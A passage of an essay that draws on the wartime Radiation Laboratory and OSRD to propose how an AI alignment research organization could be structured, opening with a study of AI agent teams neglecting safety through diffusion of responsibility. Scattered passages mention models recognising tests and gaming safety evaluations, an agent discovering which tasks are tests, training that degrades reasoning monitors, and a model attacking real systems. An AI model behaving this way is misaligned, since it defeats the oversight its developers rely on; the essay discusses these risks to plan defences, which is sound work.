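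In each team, a manager agent divided the work among eight programming agents, which could not talk to one another. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases the team's program caught was about 59 percentage points lower than the share a single agent's program caught. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychology for people's tendency to do less when others could act. The programming agents mostly kept to their own parts. They were less likely than a single agent to test the whole program, notice that it was missing sick patients and try to fix it.

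The researchers then tried various ways of organizing the team. In this table, the gain is the increase in the share of sepsis cases caught compared with the ordinary team, adjusted for differences between models. The last column shows how much of the gain those three behaviors (testing, noticing and fixing) account for.

| Arrangement | Gain, in percentage points | Share explained by the three behaviors |
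|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with a written safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight programming agents. The manager made it responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed it to change any file, including other agents' work. (The Radiation Laboratory's project engineers were similarly responsible for a whole radar, but had no authority over the component groups.) The safety document seems to have worked instead by making agents more cautious within their own parts. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help. Neither did having agents review one another's work, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems.

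Two other kinds of task gave broadly similar results. On a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, teams scored 3 to 17 points lower on safety than a single agent. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap this time, so a company can't predict how well a team will behave from how capable the model is. Combining a safety lead with a document was again the most reliable remedy, although diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap. In the other task, teams of eleven or twelve agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Claude Opus 4.1, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised the team's ethics score above a single agent's.

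In the sepsis experiment, "safer" means only that a program catches more cases, so one that treated every patient would get a perfect safety score, at four times the target cost. Srinivasan and colleagues dealt with this by using the single agent's choice as their standard, which is reasonable if the single agent chose well. They tested only Claude models, on small projects, none of which was alignment research.

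## Which of the laboratory's habits would suit an alignment organization

People who want a wartime model for AI safety usually choose the Manhattan Project. Gross and Sampat suspect this is partly because few people know about OSRD, which ran dozens of programs at once for several military customers. The Radiation Laboratory is closer to alignment work in one respect, because DuBridge's physicists had to keep improving many kinds of equipment as the war changed, while Los Alamos had one kind of weapon to design.

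### The argument over wartime models

The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) argued that the American government should compel the leading AI companies to disclose their plans in confidence and work together on safety research. The government would also build data centers with no connection to outside networks, where researchers could train and test models too risky for a private company. Only the most dangerous research would have to move there, and ordinary commercial work would continue as before.

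The highest estimate for the cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was $200 million. The Manhattan Project had cost 120 times as much, $24 billion in today's money, so it seemed that a government could afford training runs that had no commercial value.

The Foundation for American Innovation conceded that its analogy with the Manhattan Project was imperfect, but used it to argue against a pause in AI research, since the Manhattan Project had tried to master the bomb rather than delay it. The proposed project would be an odd one for safety, because it would deliberately build models far more powerful than companies could afford. The foundation accepted some risk of creating a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, in order to study it under controlled conditions.

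Other proposals concentrated on staff. *Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment* called for an institute with hundreds to thousands of researchers and engineers, and enough computing power to compete with the big companies. The institute would also hire away the people who were making AI more capable. *A+AI* (2024) suggested that a crash project under international control might need tens of thousands of researchers. At its peak, the Manhattan Project employed about 40,500 people, not counting construction workers.

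*Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026), a philosophy paper, objects that these proposals tend to assume that an AI system is either aligned or not, that alignment is mainly a technical problem, and that researchers can realistically solve it and know when they have. Any of these assumptions may be false. The paper also warns that these assumptions could encourage companies to develop AI faster than is responsible, presumably because companies see less reason to wait if they think scientists are about to solve the problem.

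Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds the comparison with nuclear weapons helpful in one way, because it draws attention to how much a single person can decide, whether a president launching missiles or a chief executive releasing a model. But Gibbons also notes that a congressional commission wanted a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI, and that the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025. The name is of little use for planning either a safety program or a race, because people use it for both.

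### Where alignment differs from radar

In March 1941 the physicists could test their radar by flying it near another aircraft and looking for an echo. Alignment researchers have no test that simple. If a model's true rate of misbehavior is p, its chance of completing n independent test tasks without misbehaving is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5 percent when p is roughly 3/n, so even if the model passes every test, a misbehavior rate as high as about 3/n remains reasonably plausible.

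A model that passes ten thousand tests without misbehaving could still misbehave at a rate of 3 in 10,000. At that rate, it would misbehave 3,000 times a day if it carried out ten million daily tasks. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model can't tell the two apart, which is doubtful for recent models.

People also have to agree on what counts as misbehavior, whereas the Coast Artillery Board could measure a radar's error in hundredths of a degree without debating values. Dung argues in *Values in science and AI alignment research* that experimental alignment research depends heavily on value judgments and that the field handles them badly. Dung wants researchers to state their values openly and accept criticism from outside the field, including from the public.

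Another difference is that alignment findings can be dangerous to share. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that most research that helps people direct AI systems probably also helps them build more capable ones. A better radar receiver would have helped Germany too, but DuBridge's staff were not going to take jobs there. Bacher was still working for the same government after he left for Los Alamos, whereas alignment researchers can leave for a competitor, as Leike and Schulman did when they moved from OpenAI to Anthropic.

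The Army and Navy decided which radars to buy, so the laboratory was not the final judge of its own work. A company's alignment team, by contrast, may help build a model, judge it, and be paid from its sales. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) quotes a complaint by Dai that "alignment work often turns into product development in disguise." The overlap is not always harmful, since a more honest model is both safer and easier to sell, but it becomes a problem when a test result would delay a release.

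### One large organization or many small ones

*A+AI* reports Kaushik and Korda's objection to any crash project, that "ten thousand researchers have ten thousand different ideas" of what AI safety means and how to achieve it. By 1940 radar researchers agreed on what they were trying to build. In alignment, a talented newcomer often starts a new line of research instead of speeding up an existing one, so four times as many people may still need much more than a quarter of the time.

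A calculation shows why this could favor many small groups. Suppose 62 groups each pursue a different idea, and each has a 3 percent chance of an important success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97⁶², or about 85 percent. If a committee put all of those people on ten ideas and the extra people didn't improve any idea's chance, the figure would fall to 26 percent. Concentrating people this way is better only if six groups working together raise an idea's chance above about 17 percent. Combining groups plausibly did this in radar, where one good receiver could improve dozens of sets.

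The best reply is that small groups often can't get what they need to test their ideas. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* says independent researchers are largely restricted to models about the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It also says AI safety has neither shared facilities like CERN's nor a single agreed aim like building a bomb. A large organization could provide shared facilities without requiring everyone to pursue the same aim.

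OSRD sometimes backed rival approaches to the same problem. In May 1942 it was paying for five methods of producing material for an atomic bomb. It had dropped one by the following spring and another soon afterwards. Backing rivals had a drawback in the penicillin program, where drug companies reportedly hesitated to build factories for the natural drug because a synthetic version might make the factories worthless.

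The objection is strong against a single national laboratory that employs most of the field, because the field would share its committee's blind spots. It is much weaker against one organization of a few hundred people among many. *A+AI* does not consider the objection fatal, but it concludes that a crash project should start relatively small, as the Radiation Laboratory did.

Small groups can also cooperate without merging. *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* describes a team of eight in London that works closely with the UK AI Security Institute's alignment researchers. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* suggests a large, closed-door annual conference to get some of the benefits of secrecy and collaboration while keeping many schools of thought.

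### Encouraging and refusing

DuBridge kept his scientists' goodwill partly because Wheeler Loomis turned down their requests. An alignment director would probably have to ration computing time more than office space, but in either case people stop coming to a director they expect to refuse them. That would do more harm in alignment, because a director may learn that a safety test is worthless only if a junior researcher mentions it, whereas faults in a radar soon become obvious.

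The arrangement relied on people accepting Loomis's answers and staying. Most of them had no better place to go in wartime, but an alignment researcher may have an offer from a competitor. A deputy who refuses a request therefore has to give reasons and, where possible, offer a smaller experiment or a later date. It would also help to publish each month how much computing time each group requested and received. Such figures might have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team hold the company to its promise.

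Safety warnings should not go through the deputy who refuses requests, because the director could then stay popular but badly informed. A deputy is also no check on the director who appointed them, so a researcher who thinks a model is unsafe also needs a way to reach the board or an outside evaluator.

With that exception, the split is worth trying. The historical support for it is thin, mainly a joke and the memories of people who liked both men. But the split takes little effort to set up and is easy to reverse.

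### The committee, with an example of 500 researchers

The Steering Committee ranked projects and left methods to the groups, and its members could carry out the rankings themselves. An independent institute can copy this fairly easily. A company's alignment team can do so only if it controls its own staff and computing budget. Otherwise, an executive may give the computers to someone else after the team's committee has ranked its projects.

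A hypothetical organization has 500 researchers in 62 groups of about eight. If each group raises one matter a month that it can't settle alone, the committee receives about 14 a week. A two-hour weekly meeting leaves about eight minutes for each.

Eight minutes is enough to approve something that everyone already supports. It is too short to explain an unfamiliar experiment to people from other divisions and hear an argument about it. The organization could divide the month's 62 matters like this:

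| Matter | Number a month | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| How to design an experiment or analyze its results | 24 | The group, after advice from a specialist elsewhere |
| Computing time, hiring and equipment within agreed limits | 16 | The deputy director |
| One group's request for another group's help | 10 | The two group leaders, or their division heads if they disagree |
| Priorities, large cancellations, dangerous findings and choices that bind other groups | 12 | The committee |

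The committee has delegated 50 of the 62 matters, so it now hears fewer than three a week and can give each about 43 minutes. If the organization doubled in size and nothing else changed, each matter would get about 22 minutes.

AI agents could fill the agenda even if the organization hired no one. If they let each group run experiments three times as fast, and each group then raised three matters a month, the total would be 186 a month, or about 43 a week. Even if the committee delegated the same share, it would have about 14 minutes for each remaining matter.

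Some technical choices belong in the table's last row, because how many other people a choice affects matters more than whether it is technical. The 1.25-centimeter wavelength was one such choice. An alignment group could make another by training a model to make its written reasoning look better. This might improve the group's own results but stop other groups' monitors from working, because they rely on that reasoning.

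Delegation also depends on a group noticing when its method is wrong. In alignment, a bad test can give reassuring results for years, so a second group should repeat a sample of the most important experiments.

Emergency decisions can't wait for a weekly meeting. NDRC's members voted on research proposals every week and sent them to Bush for a final decision, but urgent requests could go straight to Bush, who could approve them at once. If researchers find that a model is attacking a real computer system, somebody on duty needs the authority to shut the model down immediately.

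Working scientists on a committee have projects of their own to protect. When NDRC's leaders disagreed about whether atomic research deserved priority, they asked a committee of physicists who were not deeply involved in it. Before expanding or canceling one of its largest projects, an alignment organization could likewise ask researchers who are not deeply involved in that project.

The case for this habit is the strongest of the six. Meeting time is limited in any growing organization, so the habit would make sense even if it had contributed little to the Radiation Laboratory's success.

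### Divisions built around leaders

DuBridge and the committee chose their division heads before fixing the divisions' boundaries. Good research leaders are scarce in alignment too, and it is usually easier to train someone to carry out experiments than to train them to decide which ones are worth doing. If a young organization creates a division with nobody suitable to run it, the division may produce papers without much purpose.

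A radar needs the same parts no matter who is available to build it, so the laboratory would have noticed if nobody wanted to run the receiver group. Alignment has no such agreed list of parts. An organization built around five strong researchers may end up studying only the five risks that interest them, and nothing would fail in an obvious way if nobody was working on a sixth.

A separate list of risks, with a named person responsible for each, would make such gaps visible. The committee could use any blanks to decide where to recruit or which outside group to pay. The success of the safety lead in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams of AI agents gives this some support.

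Alignment leaders can also leave more easily than wartime division heads could, and the Superalignment team ended when its two leaders left. Appointing an associate head and regularly reviewing the structure both offer some protection. Gross and Sampat report that OSRD wrote research contracts for short periods, such as six months, on the informal understanding that it would extend them if the work went well. A division could have the same kind of renewable term.

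An organization that is doubling every few months can reasonably fit its structure to its leaders for a while, but this becomes a bad habit if it continues after the rush to hire has ended.

### Openness between groups

The laboratory kept few secrets from its own staff, so people could find whoever was able to help them. Across OSRD as a whole, divisions shared only what other divisions needed for their work, for security reasons. The laboratory's openness therefore depended on limiting what it shared with outsiders, and on having staff who were unlikely to take its secrets to the enemy.

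An alignment organization has a harder time keeping information inside than the laboratory did, because its people change jobs. Some of its knowledge is also dangerous in itself, such as a reliable way to make a model explain how to produce a biological weapon. And it may need to keep its test plans from the AI it is testing, which was not a problem with radar. An AI agent with access to a company's documents might find out which tasks are tests.

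Complete openness and strict secrecy would therefore both be mistakes. A reasonable compromise is to let all staff read most results, especially failed experiments, and to restrict a short list of named subjects. For each restricted result, an index open to all staff could give a harmless description and the name of someone to ask.

OSRD's malaria program offers a model for sharing information between rival organizations. Drug companies did not want competitors to see their compounds, so the program set up categories of information that companies could submit in confidence. Its final survey covered compounds from more than 100 firms and institutions. The scheme also caused serious arguments. William Mansfield Clark, who led the program, was anxious to protect the companies, while Bush wanted them to disclose more.

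AI companies could report failures of their safety methods in much the same way, to a body that removed commercially sensitive details. They would probably argue about which details were sensitive, as the drug companies did, but even an incomplete survey would keep others from repeating some failures.

The case for openness within an organization is fairly strong, provided that exceptions are few and somebody reviews them. The case for openness between competitors is much weaker, and it is weakest for findings that make models more capable.

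### Anticipating what users need

The physicists learned what officers needed, sometimes before the officers knew it, and then lent them a working radar to try. Bush recalled that most of the worthwhile programs "originated at grass roots," where civilian specialists met officers who knew the problem in the field. *The Strategy of the Boffins* (Cortes, 2026), an essay on British radar, gives users an even larger part. In Cortes's definition of strategic innovation, the user finds the application that changes how a technology creates power.

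An alignment organization's users include the engineers who train models, the staff who watch for misuse, and the people who decide whether to release a model. An engineer is more likely to adopt a monitor that has caught a problem in their own model than one they have only read about in a paper. The laboratory made a habit of building a few sets by hand for immediate use. An alignment organization could do the equivalent by giving one team a rough tool and watching what they do with it.

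Users need help even with a good tool. OSRD found that soldiers testing a new device on their own often misused it or drew the wrong conclusions, so it sent scientists into the field with its equipment. The scientists also tried to stop soldiers from using a device for jobs it could not do. This kind of misuse is a serious danger in alignment. A monitor that is good at spotting stolen passwords provides very little evidence about whether a model would lie to its developers, but an executive in a hurry may take a clean result to mean that the model is safe in general.

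Frequent changes of liaison officer also made OSRD's work with the military harder. OSRD partly solved this by keeping contacts at several levels. An alignment team that relies on one friendly executive could suddenly lose its access if that executive leaves.

All of these habits transfer well to people who build safety tools, but badly to people who decide whether a model is safe, because their customers would prefer to hear that it is. Gunners would soon have found out if Ridenour had oversold his radar, but if an evaluator wrongly tells a company that its model is safe, nobody may find out until the model does harm.

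The same people can build models and judge them in a very small team, but a growing team should separate the two jobs early. The people who judge models should report to someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the release date. Outside evaluators help too, as long as the company can't choose which of their conclusions the public sees.

### One blunt test for every project

Rabi may never have asked his question about Germans, but Bush had a documented rule that was nearly as simple. According to Gross and Sampat, Bush's first condition for any project was that it would help win the war. The rule saved time because everyone agreed on the goal and could usually see how a radar or a rocket would contribute to it.

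Alignment researchers agree much less about their goal, as the title of *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) suggests. For example, training a model to follow its user's instructions can conflict with training it to refuse harmful ones. Even the boundaries of the field are uncertain. *PSA*, a post arguing that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, says it is debatable whether many projects count. Its two writers work on AI safety but say they do not work on alignment.

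A single numerical target would therefore be harmful. If every project had to reduce the rate of bad behavior on a standard test, researchers would get good at that test, and a model that merely recognized the test would score well. The score would be most misleading for deceptive models, which are the ones people worry about most.

It is safer to ask the same plain question about every project, such as "Which failure would this help us prevent or detect, and how would we know if it didn't work?" A group building a monitor should be able to answer in a few sentences. If it can't say what result would make it give up, the committee can weigh that when judging the project.

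The question also makes people think about particular failures. *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard* includes a summary of research on organizations that must be unusually reliable, which advises them to anticipate and track failures. It warns that people tend to interpret events to fit their plans, though it also says that not all of the advice will suit an AI laboratory. If each project listed the failures it expected, the committee could check the list a year later and at least see how often its researchers had worried about the wrong things.

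Some research should be exempt from having to show a practical use. Purcell's group did not have to say what its ideas were good for, and a group studying how neural networks represent concepts may not be able to say. The organization's committee could set aside a fixed share of its staff and computing power for such work.

The right size for that share depends on how much time is left. Conant thought basic research should be done before a crisis, because once one starts, people have to make do with the knowledge they have. *Manhattan project for aligned AI* describes a scenario in which scientists and governments take the danger seriously only when extremely capable AI is months or a few years away, and then start a crash program. Its researchers would have little time for basic research, so they would depend on what alignment researchers had already learned.
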